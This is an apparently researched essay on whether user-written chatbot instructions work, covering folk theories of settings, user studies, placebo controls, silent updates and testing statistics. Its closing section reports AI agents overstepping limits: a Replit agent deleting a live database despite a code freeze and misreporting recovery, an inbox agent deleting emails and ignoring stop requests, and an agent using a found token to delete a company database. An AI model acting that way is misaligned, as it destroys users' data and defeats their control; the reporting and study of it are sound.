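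OpenAI's pages don't explain how either menu works. The software could add a sentence to the model's input, such as "use fewer emojis", or steer the model in some other way. OpenAI says ChatGPT "will try to follow" the chosen style, which is consistent with added text but doesn't prove that the menus work that way.

Anthropic is more open about its coding agent, Claude Code. *Output styles* states that output styles modify the agent's system prompt, so choosing one from the menu has the same kind of effect as writing an instruction. The built-in styles include Concise and Explanatory, and users can add their own. The setting can fail without a warning. Anthropic notes that a user who types "explanatory" instead of "Explanatory" in the settings file gets the default style.

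Anthropic is removing the styles menu from the Claude chatbot, along with most of the preset styles, including Concise and Formal. It is converting users' own styles into skills, which users call up by typing a command. Skills are packages of instructions, so these styles probably also reach the model as text.

| Control | Who can set it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Developers, on some models | Software divides the scores by *T* |
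| Claude's effort level | Developers | A parameter sent with the request; Anthropic's guide doesn't explain what happens inside the model |
| GPT-5's verbosity | Developers | A parameter sent with the request; how it affects the model is not disclosed |
| Claude Code's output styles | Users | Text in the system prompt |
| ChatGPT's personalities and characteristics | Users | Not disclosed |
| A scale in custom instructions | Users | Text in the model's input |

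### What the theory gets right

Chatbots do have settings, and the new menus make it more natural to think of them as machines with settings. People who think this way are wrong, however, to believe that text written like a setting becomes one. In the Reddit user's coding instructions, "temperature: 0.2" and "tone: formal" appear side by side and look equally technical. The second can work because it is an ordinary request the model can follow, and "please use a formal tone" would probably work about as well.

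A scale can still be useful as shorthand. Once the user has defined V=1 and V=3, they can request a different length by typing three characters. This works like two colleagues agreeing on what "priority 1" means, and it doesn't require a built-in length setting in the model. The theory misleads users when they expect the numbers to mean more than they have defined, for example that V=2 will fall exactly halfway between the other two.

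Whether "temperature: 0.2" is a harmless mistake depends on what the user wanted. If they wanted conventional code, the number may lead the model to produce it, though "use the most common approach and standard libraries" is a more direct instruction. If they wanted the same code every time, wording can't guarantee that, because it can't turn off the random choice of tokens. Google doesn't guarantee identical replies even to developers who fix the seed, the number that starts the random selection.

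## Why do users misjudge whether their fixes work?

A user who saves the instruction "temperature: 0.2" and then gets tidy, conventional code will probably conclude that it worked, though the model might have written the same code anyway. To find out, the user would have to compare many replies with and without the instruction. People rarely do this, even when they have a tool that makes it easy.

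### Repairing a recipe chatbot

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues asked ten people who were not AI experts to improve a chatbot that talked users through a recipe. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The design tool let participants edit the chatbot's instructions, chat with it and try new instructions on earlier conversations, so they could have checked whether a fix for one conversation helped or harmed the others.

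Instead, they tested opportunistically. When they noticed a fault while chatting, they changed the instructions and checked whether the fault had gone. If it had, they tended to stop there. If it hadn't, they often decided that the chatbot couldn't do what they wanted. In both cases they drew a general conclusion from a single example.

Participants also carried over expectations from instructing people. They preferred telling the chatbot what to do and were reluctant to give it examples of good replies, although examples often worked well with GPT-3. A human assistant would probably need only a clear explanation and might find a script insulting.

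Some of these difficulties came from the model. GPT-3 often failed to follow plain instructions, whereas Anand and Chattaraj found that newer models usually follow a single instruction. Users today rarely need to supply examples for a simple request. But better models can make testing harder, because a fault that appears in one reply in 20 is easier to miss than one that appears in every second reply.

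People still test their fixes casually, as they did with GPT-3. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reviews research on programming with AI and concludes that prompting is fragile even for sophisticated users. People struggle to predict how a model will interpret their words. Without a clear standard for a good reply, they revise blindly and lose track of which version worked.

Professionals who build products on language models have the same problem. In interviews for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), they described "vibe checks", in which they try some prompts and see if the output feels right. One graded test outputs but still said the process was "based on vibes".

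### Predicting a chatbot's personality

In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn tested whether people can predict the effects of their own instructions. They asked 80 American adults to write a system prompt for a companion chatbot that would provide emotional support in difficult times. Before chatting with it, participants predicted its personality on eight scales from 0 to 10, such as one from sycophantic to honest. They then had ten minutes to talk to it and could change the prompt whenever they liked.

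The researchers compared these predictions with scores they calculated from the internal activity of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. For empathy, they gave the model some prompts that demanded compassion and others that demanded detachment, and recorded its activity as it replied. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction, **b**, that represents empathy. They then recorded the model's activity, **a**, at the end of a participant's prompt and calculated how far it extended in that direction:

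*s* = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

Finally, they rescaled the scores so that 1 was the highest score they could get with prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible. They scored the two ends of each scale as separate traits, giving 16 traits. They dropped "toxic" because none of the participants' prompts registered as toxic.

The predictions were better than guesses. For all 15 remaining traits, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have prompts that scored higher on it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. But on average they misjudged the amount for 11 traits. These are some of the errors, measured in Cohen's d, the average error divided by how much the errors varied between people, where 0.8 is conventionally large.

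| Trait | What people expected | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | Too much | 1.19 |
| Honest | Too much | 1.06 |
| Factual | Too much | 0.98 |
| Empathetic | Too much | 0.74 |
| Sycophantic | Too little | 0.42 |
| Serious | Too little | 1.82 |

Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias because participants expected more of the good traits and less sycophancy than their chatbots showed. Optimism doesn't explain the largest error, which concerned seriousness, a trait that is neither good nor bad. It also doesn't explain why participants slightly underestimated how respectful their chatbots would be. The 11 errors overlap because traits such as honest and sycophantic are opposite ends of one scale. Someone who expects too much honesty will usually expect too little sycophancy. Even so, participants misjudged at least one end of every scale.

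Participants were very satisfied with the results, and one wrote, "I'm so proud of it." When asked whether they had arrived at the character they wanted, they gave an average answer of about 6 out of 7, after writing an average of only 1.6 prompts each.

The short session may explain why they revised so little. Every change to the prompt erased the conversation, and several participants said ten minutes was not enough. In the survey by Skjuve and colleagues, where most people had used their AI for at least six months, many described a long process of trial and error. People do revise their instructions when they have time, but they may still be unable to tell from their tests which version is better.

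### A display that people liked

If people misjudge their prompts because they can't see what the prompts do, showing them the effects should help. Karny and colleagues therefore showed 42 participants a circular diagram of their prompt's trait scores before they started chatting. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

The diagram made no measurable difference to what people designed. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 prompts on average, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar scores. People who saw the diagram were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet they rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, and most wanted to use it again.

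Users with the diagram also trusted their chatbots more at the end, averaging 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 for the other group. This is weak evidence that the diagram increased trust, because they were already slightly more trusting before the chat and trust changed by similar amounts in both groups.

At least one participant learned something from the diagram. They had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw that the diagram gave both little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot. Karny and colleagues suggest the task may have been too easy for the diagram to matter much, since most sensible prompts for a supportive chatbot produce an acceptable one.

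### How good was the yardstick?

In the study, people's predictions differed from the scores, but the scores could also be wrong. To check them, Karny and colleagues had another language model write prompts that asked for each trait at one of five levels. These levels explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the scales, including empathy, but only about 57% for sycophancy and 34% for the scale from hallucinatory to truthful. The findings about honesty and factual accuracy therefore rest on weaker measurements than the finding about empathy.

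The scores also come from the model's activity after it has read the prompt, not from what the chatbot said to the participant. A prompt about helping someone through a hard time is itself serious, which may partly explain why the prompts scored so much higher for seriousness than their writers expected, even if some of the chatbots went on to make jokes.

The scale may have exaggerated participants' errors. A score of 1 represents a prompt devoted entirely to one trait, but a participant might ask for warmth, honesty and humour in the same paragraph. Each trait could then score well below 1, making a reasonable prediction look too high. Karny and colleagues add that converting coarse ratings into scores may have made predictions seem more extreme than they were.

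The study is good evidence that people know roughly which way their instructions push a chatbot, but weaker evidence about how badly they misjudge how strong the effect is. A more direct test would ask people to predict how their chatbot will answer particular messages, then compare the predictions with its replies.

### Three clean replies

Even an unbiased user can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a short test. Replies to the same prompt vary, as *How to Ask the AI* (2026) notes, so a fault may be missing from one reply even if the instruction didn't work.

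Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 20% of its replies, and the user saves an instruction that has no effect. Each new reply still has an 80% chance of containing no flattery, so the chance that three in a row contain none is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. About half of the users who test the instruction on three replies will think it worked.

The chance of being fooled depends on how common the fault is and how many replies the user reads:

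| How often the fault appears | 3 replies | 10 replies | 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 50% of replies | 12.5% | 0.1% | less than 0.01% |
| In 20% of replies | 51% | 11% | 1.2% |
| In 5% of replies | 86% | 60% | 36% |

If a fault appears in 20% of replies, a user needs to check 14 replies to bring the chance that a useless fix appears to work below 5%. Rarer faults require much longer tests. If a chatbot invents a reference in one reply out of 20, a useless instruction against invented references will appear to work in more than a third of 20-reply tests.

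Three replies without flattery are some evidence that an instruction worked. If a user initially thinks the instruction is equally likely to be useless or a complete cure, three such replies should raise their confidence in a cure from 50% to about 66%, because a cure would always produce this result and a useless instruction, which leaves the flattery rate at 20%, would produce it 51% of the time. But an instruction that only halves the rate, to 10%, would produce it 73% of the time.

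Users can also reject an instruction that works. If an instruction cuts flattery from 20% of replies to 5%, there is still a 14% chance that at least one of the next three replies will contain flattery. People who give up after one failure, as some did with the recipe chatbot, would sometimes discard their best fix.

Useless instructions look better than they are because of when people write them. Users tend to act when the chatbot has just annoyed them, which is often after an unusually bad run. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 20% of its replies, and the user writes an instruction after finding flattery in two replies out of three. A run at least that bad happens only about one time in ten. The next three replies will contain 0.6 flattering ones on average, even if the user does nothing. The user sees a real improvement that the instruction didn't cause. Statisticians call this regression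 to the mean.

This assumes that the user recognises the fault when it appears, but only half of Shi's participants recognised the flattery about their IQ. If 20% of a chatbot's replies are flattering and the user notices half of those, the user will see flattery in only 10% of replies, and a useless instruction will pass the three-reply test 73% of the time.

*Promptomatix* (2025), which describes a system for improving prompts automatically, recommends running each version of a prompt 10 to 20 times. This is enough to reveal a large improvement but not always a modest one. Suppose an instruction cuts a fault from 20% of replies to 10%, and a user collects 20 replies with it and 20 without it. The replies with the instruction will contain fewer faults only about 75% of the time. Otherwise the two versions will tie, or the better one will look worse.

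These calculations also treat each reply as independent, which is rarely true within one conversation. A model tends to continue in the style of its earlier replies, so three clean replies in one chat are weaker evidence that a fix works than three in separate chats. However, testing only first replies would miss most of the sycophancy that the FIGS tests found.

### Controls that do nothing

People's expectations can also affect how good the replies seem. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in a social media feed were. For some people, the slider actually put the posts in random order. People were more satisfied with their feeds when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

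A control that does nothing can still improve people's experience, much like a placebo in medicine. In the original study, the placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. In that study, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a placebo slider, another button or no control. Offering a slider raised satisfaction by only about 0.13 points on the same scale.

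Fewer than a third of the people given the placebo slider used it, and only those who did seemed slightly more satisfied. For them, the slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Satisfaction did not rise when the researchers randomised the feed without offering a slider, or when they offered a button that only swapped the first two items. Hsu and colleagues therefore think the effect came from people's expectations rather than from fresh content or the pleasure of clicking.

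They also suggest that the effect was larger in 2018 because the original feed showed ten posts at a time, so even a random slider gave people something new to read. In the later study, people could see more posts just by scrolling.

Choice alone probably doesn't make people feel in control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, testing the older idea that choosing something, such as a lottery ticket, makes people feel luckier. Choosing rarely made participants feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted.

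Expectations may affect how people rate chatbots. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people two versions of a fictional model. One had five stars for performance and a poor energy grade, and the other had three stars and a good energy grade. Both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who saw both labels, those who chose the three-star version were less satisfied than those who chose the five-star version (median ratings of 5.33 and 6.00) and thought the answers were worse. But participants chose their own version, so people who prefer a greener model may simply be harder to please.

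### Are custom instructions placebos?

Unlike a fake slider, a saved instruction normally reaches the model and may change the reply, but the change may not be the one the user wanted. A user who asks for "more rigorous" answers might get longer sentences and more technical terms, and mistake these for rigour. This could be more convincing than a true placebo because the user can see that something has changed. Users are less likely to be misled when the result is easy to check, as with an instruction not to use miles.

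Writing an instruction takes more thought than moving a slider, which might strengthen the writer's expectations. Skjuve and colleagues found that 79% of their participants thought customization had improved the practical support they got. Several trusted the answers more because they had defined the AI's tone, values or sources themselves. One reported "accuracy rates of over 90 percent". The researchers didn't assess the AI's answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was real. They warn that customization could create "pseudo-autonomy", in which people feel they have more control over these systems than they do.

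They also cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and forgave its mistakes more readily. If this applies to custom instructions, the people who put the most work into a fix may be the most likely to excuse its failures.

Nobody appears to have let people save custom instructions, secretly discarded them for half the participants, and asked everyone how much the chatbot had improved. Without such a test, the small effect Hsu and colleagues found is a reason not to assume that satisfaction with custom instructions is mostly a placebo effect. The high ratings in the study by Karny and colleagues don't show whether it is, because every participant wrote a prompt and there was no standard chatbot for comparison.

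### When the chatbot changes

A user might test an instruction thoroughly and still be wrong about whether it works a month later, because the provider has changed the chatbot. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how well different versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met the requirements of the same prompts. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but in 22.9% of cases the newer version did worse.

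Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't mention. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. A user who liked the old layout had no reason to ask for it. If the update arrived just after they saved an instruction about tone, they might have blamed the instruction for the denser text.

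Providers don't always announce such changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as any change that materially affects how a system behaves towards users and isn't publicly disclosed. A provider can make one without modifying the model itself, for example by editing the system prompt, adjusting a safety filter or sending some questions to a different model.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a likely case of a company changing its chatbot. In October 2025, researchers repeatedly gave Grok 4 the same prompt about an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific claim. On the web version, its scores for the claim ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. Scores through the API that developers use had not changed, which suggests that xAI had altered something on the website rather than the model. The company published no explanation.

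Some changes last only a few days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same political questions to several chatbots twice a day. On several days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data, and its political answers changed on exactly those days. Mistral's answers, by contrast, changed in the middle of the month, when its chat interface also changed, and stayed different.

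Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. A user who saved the instruction "don't take sides" that week could have compared dozens of replies from before and after, found a clear improvement and credited the instruction. To avoid this mistake, they would have had to test the chatbot with and without the instruction on the same day.

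## What helps users write better fixes?

There is better evidence for aids that point people to a system's mistakes or give the system missing information than for teaching people how the system works. Teaching should help if users write poor instructions because they misunderstand the chatbot, but experiments with simpler systems support this only weakly.

### Teaching people how a radio station works

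In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested whether a more accurate mental model helps people correct a music recommender. They built an internet radio service, AuPair, which played artists similar to one the user named. Users could correct it by rating a song, saying what was wrong with it, or adding a rule such as "Never play songs from the 1980's". Like a standing instruction, a rule applied to everything AuPair played afterwards.

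The 62 participants, only one of whom knew any computer science, used AuPair for five days. All had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. About half, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked, including how it decided that two artists were similar. They could use this knowledge to steer AuPair, since a specific word such as "Merseybeat" worked better than a common one such as "oldies".

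On the first and last days, participants answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. They also said how many options they could rule out, so they lost more points for a confident wrong answer than for a guess.

People who had the extra tutorial scored higher on both days. Using AuPair for five days did not significantly improve either group's scores, but it did make the group without the extra tutorial more confident. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost the same as in the group with the extra tutorial. Chatbot users may also become more confident in a folk theory over time without it becoming more accurate.

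The better-informed group did not clearly get better radio stations. Only the listener can judge whether a station suits them, so the researchers asked how satisfied people were and whether adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort. Neither the extra tutorial nor a high final score predicted satisfaction. People whose scores improved most over the five days were more likely to say the effort was worthwhile (p = 0.041), but improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), so the abstract's claim that these people were "significantly more likely" to get what they wanted is too strong.

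It is also unclear whether understanding led to better results or the reverse. Kulesza and colleagues think better understanding made corrections more efficient, but people whose stations were going well may have learned more from them. AuPair's small music library may have hidden some of the benefit, since no correction could make it play a song it didn't have.

### Explanations and controls together

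In a smaller study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 17 people written explanations of why a recommender had chosen their songs. People who received the most complete and accurate explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding. Some who received oversimplified explanations distrusted them. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a sheet listing everything it used. Those who understood the recommender better were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the songs. The study did not measure how well participants could correct the recommender.

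A later experiment found a clearer benefit. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 77 people to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. One group could only label messages, while the other used EluciDebug, a version that also showed which words affected the sorting and let people add, remove or reweight them. After 30 minutes, the EluciDebug group scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked. Their programs were also more accurate, scoring 0.85 versus 0.77, where 1 is perfect.

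We can't tell how much of this came from understanding, because the same people got both the explanations and the extra controls. People who understood the program better tended to have more accurate programs, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The EluciDebug group's advantage also reversed when the researchers recalculated accuracy using every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. The group without explanations then scored 0.94 and the EluciDebug group 0.87, because the first group had labelled almost four times as many messages. So a user who understands less can still do better by supplying more examples.

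These results may not apply to chatbots. EluciDebug's explanations showed users which words had too much influence, and users could then reduce it. Learning that a language model predicts tokens doesn't show a user which words to change in an instruction. EluciDebug's designers also made sure that it always acted on a correction, whereas a chatbot may ignore one. And what people learned about these systems stayed true throughout the experiments, while a provider can change a chatbot without notice.

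Teaching people what different instructions do may be more useful than teaching them how the model works inside. The researchers did some of this in AuPair's tutorial, where they went through each action a user could take and explained how the recommender would respond. A similar lesson for chatbot users could explain that typing a temperature in an instruction doesn't change the model's actual temperature setting.

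### When people can predict a system

The predictable algorithms in the feed experiment by Popowski and colleagues were available, compact and aligned. For each of these conditions, the table gives a feed from the experiment that fails it and a chatbot instruction that probably would too.

| Condition | What it requires | A feed that fails | An instruction that probably fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea comes readily to mind | Posts with a high proportion of commas come first | A line in a system prompt that the user can't see |
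| Compact | The behaviour fits a single idea | The ranking combines engagement, toxicity and factual tone in a complicated way | "Be more rigorous", which could mean better sources, more caution or longer arguments |
| Aligned | The system applies the idea as the person would | The ranking uses likes, but with random noise added | "Be concise", if the user and the model disagree about what is too long |

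Participants correctly predicted which of two posts a feed would rank higher 85% of the time when the feed met all three conditions, and 54% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. The hardest to predict of the five feeds that met all three conditions (79.6%) was still easier than the easiest of the others (61.6%).

A single instruction such as "use metric units" can probably meet the conditions. But a chatbot with 20 saved instructions, stored memories and a hidden system prompt is neither compact nor fully available. A chatbot that follows instructions inconsistently is also harder to predict. People found a plain ranking by likes easy to predict, but they predicted the feed with noisy likes correctly only slightly more than 60% of the time.

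More than 50 participants responded to wrong predictions by adding factors to their theory. One started with the time of posting, then added engagement and possibly politics, without saying how these combined. A theory like this is hard to disprove because some combination could explain almost anything. A chatbot user who blames each failure on a new cause could end up with a similar theory, and might add another line to their instructions each time.

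Users can write an instruction that expresses a single idea, such as "Give a source for every figure", instead of a vague one like "Be more rigorous". This should make the effect easier to predict, but the experiment tested predictions about fixed feeds, not people's ability to correct a chatbot.

### Finding mistakes and comparing replies

People find more mistakes when they are shown where mistakes are likely. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) had 48 people with little or no training in computer science check a program that had sorted 200 messages into four topics and got about 30 wrong. In ten minutes, people found an average of 6.5 mistakes when searching on their own and 12.2 when the display highlighted the messages with the lowest confidence scores. They also rated the highlighted display as more helpful (5.3 out of 7, compared with 2.9), but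 the number of mistakes they found is better evidence that it worked.

But confidence scores can miss important mistakes. The program filed a question about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, a religious group, under computers and gave that choice a high confidence score. Only 9 of 24 people found this mistake with the confidence scores, compared with 19 of 23 when the display highlighted messages with few words the program could use. People who test a chatbot instruction should therefore include some unusual requests as well as ones they expect to fail.

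Groce and colleagues studied a sorting program, and a chatbot's replies don't normally come with confidence scores. Another language model can search for failures instead, but in the *Offscript* audit, both human reviewers confirmed only about a fifth of the conversations the auditor flagged. Automated tests can find replies worth checking, but the user still has to judge them.

Users can check whether an instruction changed anything by comparing replies with and without it. Zhao and colleagues evaluated their browser extension, Knoll, this way, showing judges both answers to each question in random order. Users could similarly have someone else shuffle the replies, so that they don't favour the ones written under their own instruction.

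The Knoll comparison measured the quality of answers, not whether seeing such pairs helps people write instructions. Offering the option may not be enough, since the people improving the recipe chatbot had a similar one and rarely used it systematically. EluciDebug required less effort because it automatically highlighted any message whose predicted topic had just changed, but its study didn't test this feature separately.

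### Controls, shared knowledge and rewriting

Clark and colleagues propose replacing some free-text instructions with structured controls. They describe a user's preferences as a profile with three parts:

*E* = ⟨*r*, *p*, *t*⟩

Here *r* is a number from 0 (the user most wants to avoid false information) to 1 (the user most wants complete answers). The second part, *p*, ranks possible answers by how well their presentation suits the user, and *t* records which aids, such as citations, the user wants. The chatbot has its own profile, and a problem arises when it is too far from the user's.

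A control for *r* would make users face the choice they can overlook when they write "never say you can't answer." This is a proposal, and it doesn't show that such controls improve answers. EluciDebug offers some indirect support, since each correction improved the program about twice as much when people could adjust words as when they could only label messages. But those controls actually changed the program, whereas a chatbot might not follow its settings. Clark and colleagues also want users to be able to check whether the chatbot followed them, since otherwise a control could be no better than a placebo slider.

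Knoll helps with a different problem, a chatbot that lacks the facts it needs. Users can write a module of knowledge, such as the policies for a university course, or add one that someone else has shared. Knoll improved answers to questions that needed outside knowledge. When it added an irrelevant module, it did little harm on average. In those cases, judges preferred its answers 54.8% of the time, which is close to even.

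A module can help only if its contents are good. Knoll correctly added a module of application tips for someone drafting an internship application, but all three judges preferred the answer without it. Some users also doubted modules written by others. One couldn't tell whether an apparently wrong answer came from the model or from a mistake in the module. Shared modules could therefore spread untested, as copied prompts do.

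Other tools help users with wording. *Programming with a Programming Language* (Fiannaca and Kulkarni, 2023) describes an editor that identifies the parts of a prompt and makes it easier to read and change, much as code editors do for programs. The paper reports early feedback from experts, but this is weak evidence, since people also liked the trait diagram that made no measurable difference to their chatbots.

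An assistant that rewrites instructions could turn bans into defaults, which worked better than bans in the experiments with simulated people. But the assistant has to guess the user's aim from the original wording, and a polished instruction may look better than it is, so the user should test it.

### A test a user could run

A user whose chatbot praises every business plan could follow the five steps below to write an instruction meant to stop this. Separate studies support some of the steps, but none of them tested the whole procedure.

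1. State the aim as something you can check in a reply. "Less flattery" might become "The reply points out the main weakness of a weak plan." The support for this is indirect: research on prompting suggests that people without a clear standard revise blindly.
2. Collect failing cases. Save five messages about weak plans that the chatbot praised, including an unusual one. The experiment by Groce and colleagues supports looking where mistakes are likely, although it used a sorting program.
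3. Change one thing. Add a single instruction, such as "Begin with the most serious weakness of any plan", and leave the others alone. The main reason is logical, since a user who adds three instructions at once can't tell which one helped. Tests of long lists also show that instructions can interfere with each other.
4. Repeat the runs. On the same day, send each message four times with the instruction and four times without it, using a new chat each time and switching memory off. Then count the replies that fail the aim in each set of 20. Statistics supports this step, because replies vary and regression to the mean would improve some of them anyway.
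5. Check for side effects. Submit a sound plan, ask for help with something unrelated and mention some bad news. Continue at least one conversation for several turns. This step has good evidence from tests on chatbots, in which strict instructions against flattery made several models colder and most of the flattery came after the first reply.

For step 4, suppose that eight of the 20 replies without the instruction fail, and two of the 20 with it fail. If the instruction had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in its favour only about 3% of the time. If the counts were six and four, the figure would be about 36%, so the user would have learned little. Both figures depend on the replies being independent, which is only roughly true when the same messages recur.

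Few people will read 40 replies to test a one-sentence instruction. Groce and colleagues cite research on spreadsheets suggesting that users may be willing to check fewer than ten cases. For an instruction not to use miles, a few replies about distances may be enough, because mistakes are obvious and easy to correct. Reading all 40 makes more sense when an instruction affects advice about money or health.

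## What do user-written fixes mean for oversight?

A user who tests a saved instruction is overseeing one assistant. The provider oversees the model behind all of its users' assistants, and researchers and regulators try to oversee the provider. Saved instructions help users most, because they can improve an assistant within seconds, though they aren't guaranteed to work. They help providers, researchers and regulators only if somebody treats them as evidence of a fault in the model. They also make outside testing harder, because the version that researchers examine may differ from the one people use.

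### Requests and permissions

A custom instruction is a request that the model interprets along with the rest of its input, and the compliance tests show that the model sometimes fails to follow it. Such failures matter more when the model runs an agent, which can delete files or send emails as well as write replies.

To delete an email, the model writes a command and a separate program carries it out. A permission setting determines which commands that program blocks. The program doesn't have to interpret what the user meant. If the setting forbids deletion, the email stays in the inbox whatever the model writes.

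| What the user wants | As an instruction | As an enforced permission |
|---|---|---|
| To keep all emails | "Don't delete anything until I say so" | The agent's account can read emails but not delete them |
| To protect customer data | "Don't change anything this week" | The agent can reach only a copy of the data |
| To avoid surprise purchases | "Ask before you buy anything" | The payment goes through only after the user confirms it |
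| To get less flattery | "Don't praise my plans" | None |

Most custom instructions, like the one about flattery, are hard for a program to check. A program can easily recognise a command to delete an email, but deciding whether a sentence is flattery takes judgement, so an automatic check would probably rely on another language model. Users can only ask a chatbot for the tone and honesty they want.

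Permissions can also be too coarse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11, and the other seven went too far. Spending, sending and deleting each included both kinds. A permission that allowed all spending would therefore let through an unwanted purchase, while a ban would block a necessary one. The agent could ask each time, but then the user would have to read every request properly.

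### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. By SaaStr's account, he repeated this instruction, eleven times in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

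Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which held the real records. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it himself. The agent also said it had "panicked". Since it was wrong about the recovery, there is little reason to trust its explanation of its own behavior.

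The agent could do this much damage because it was working on live data. The app had one database for testing and real use, which SaaStr hadn't realised. Masad soon announced that Replit would separate the two, and according to Replit's current documentation, a published app gets its own production database. He also promised a mode in which the agent can only discuss changes. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a code freeze.

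### The runaway inbox agent

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, knows far more about AI than most users. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). On her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails and didn't stop when she told it to from her phone. She had to run to the computer that hosted it.

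Reports differ on how much email Summer Yue lost. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told a conference that an AI agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry records only an attempt to delete emails.

According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), Yue blames compaction. When an agent's input grows too long, the software condenses it into a summary, which can leave out an instruction. Her real inbox was much larger than the test one, so the test could not have revealed the problem. When she asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it said yes and admitted violating the instruction. This doesn't disprove her explanation, because her question had just put the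 instruction back into the input.

An experiment supports the idea that losing an instruction can be dangerous. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested five models under pressure to finish tasks in ten fields, with both an unsafe shortcut and a permitted route available. What the paper calls loss of control occurred in 62% of 250 runs when the agents had only a degraded version of their limits, and in none of 250 when the original limits stayed in the input. The true rate with the original limits could still be above zero, since a failure rate of 1.2% would produce no failures in 250 independent runs about one time in 20. Models also break rules that are in their input, as GPT-5.5 did when it dismissed an employee after finding no authorisation.

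Agents often overstep in less dramatic ways. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhiping Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks in which an agent could either stay within what the user had allowed or go beyond it. The tasks are based on 44 cases from sources such as social media and news reports. In one case, an agent with permission to consult a developer forum posted there under the user's name and revealed sensitive code.

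SmarterArticles reports that four recent models overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The tasks were designed to tempt the models, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But the agents that completed more tasks overstepped just as often as the others, and more reasoning made no reliable difference. Users therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be better at respecting the limits they set.

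Enforced limits have to be set correctly too. In April 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. Railway offers tokens limited to one project, but this one gave access to the customer's whole account. Railway recovered the data and now delays all such deletions by 48 hours so customers can undo them.

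A delay is useful because agents work faster than people can react. In a later case, a developer reportedly lost 48,000 files to Claude Code in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*).

### When a rule replaces checking

Yue trusted the agent with a large task because it had done well on a small one, a decision she called a "rookie mistake". A written rule may encourage this kind of trust by making users feel they have already dealt with the risk.

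The evidence for this is indirect. Some of the people Skjuve and colleagues surveyed trusted an AI more because they had customised it. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Bush and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 students and staff at a German university with its own customised chatbot. The 116 who used both this chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's more and said it made things up less often.

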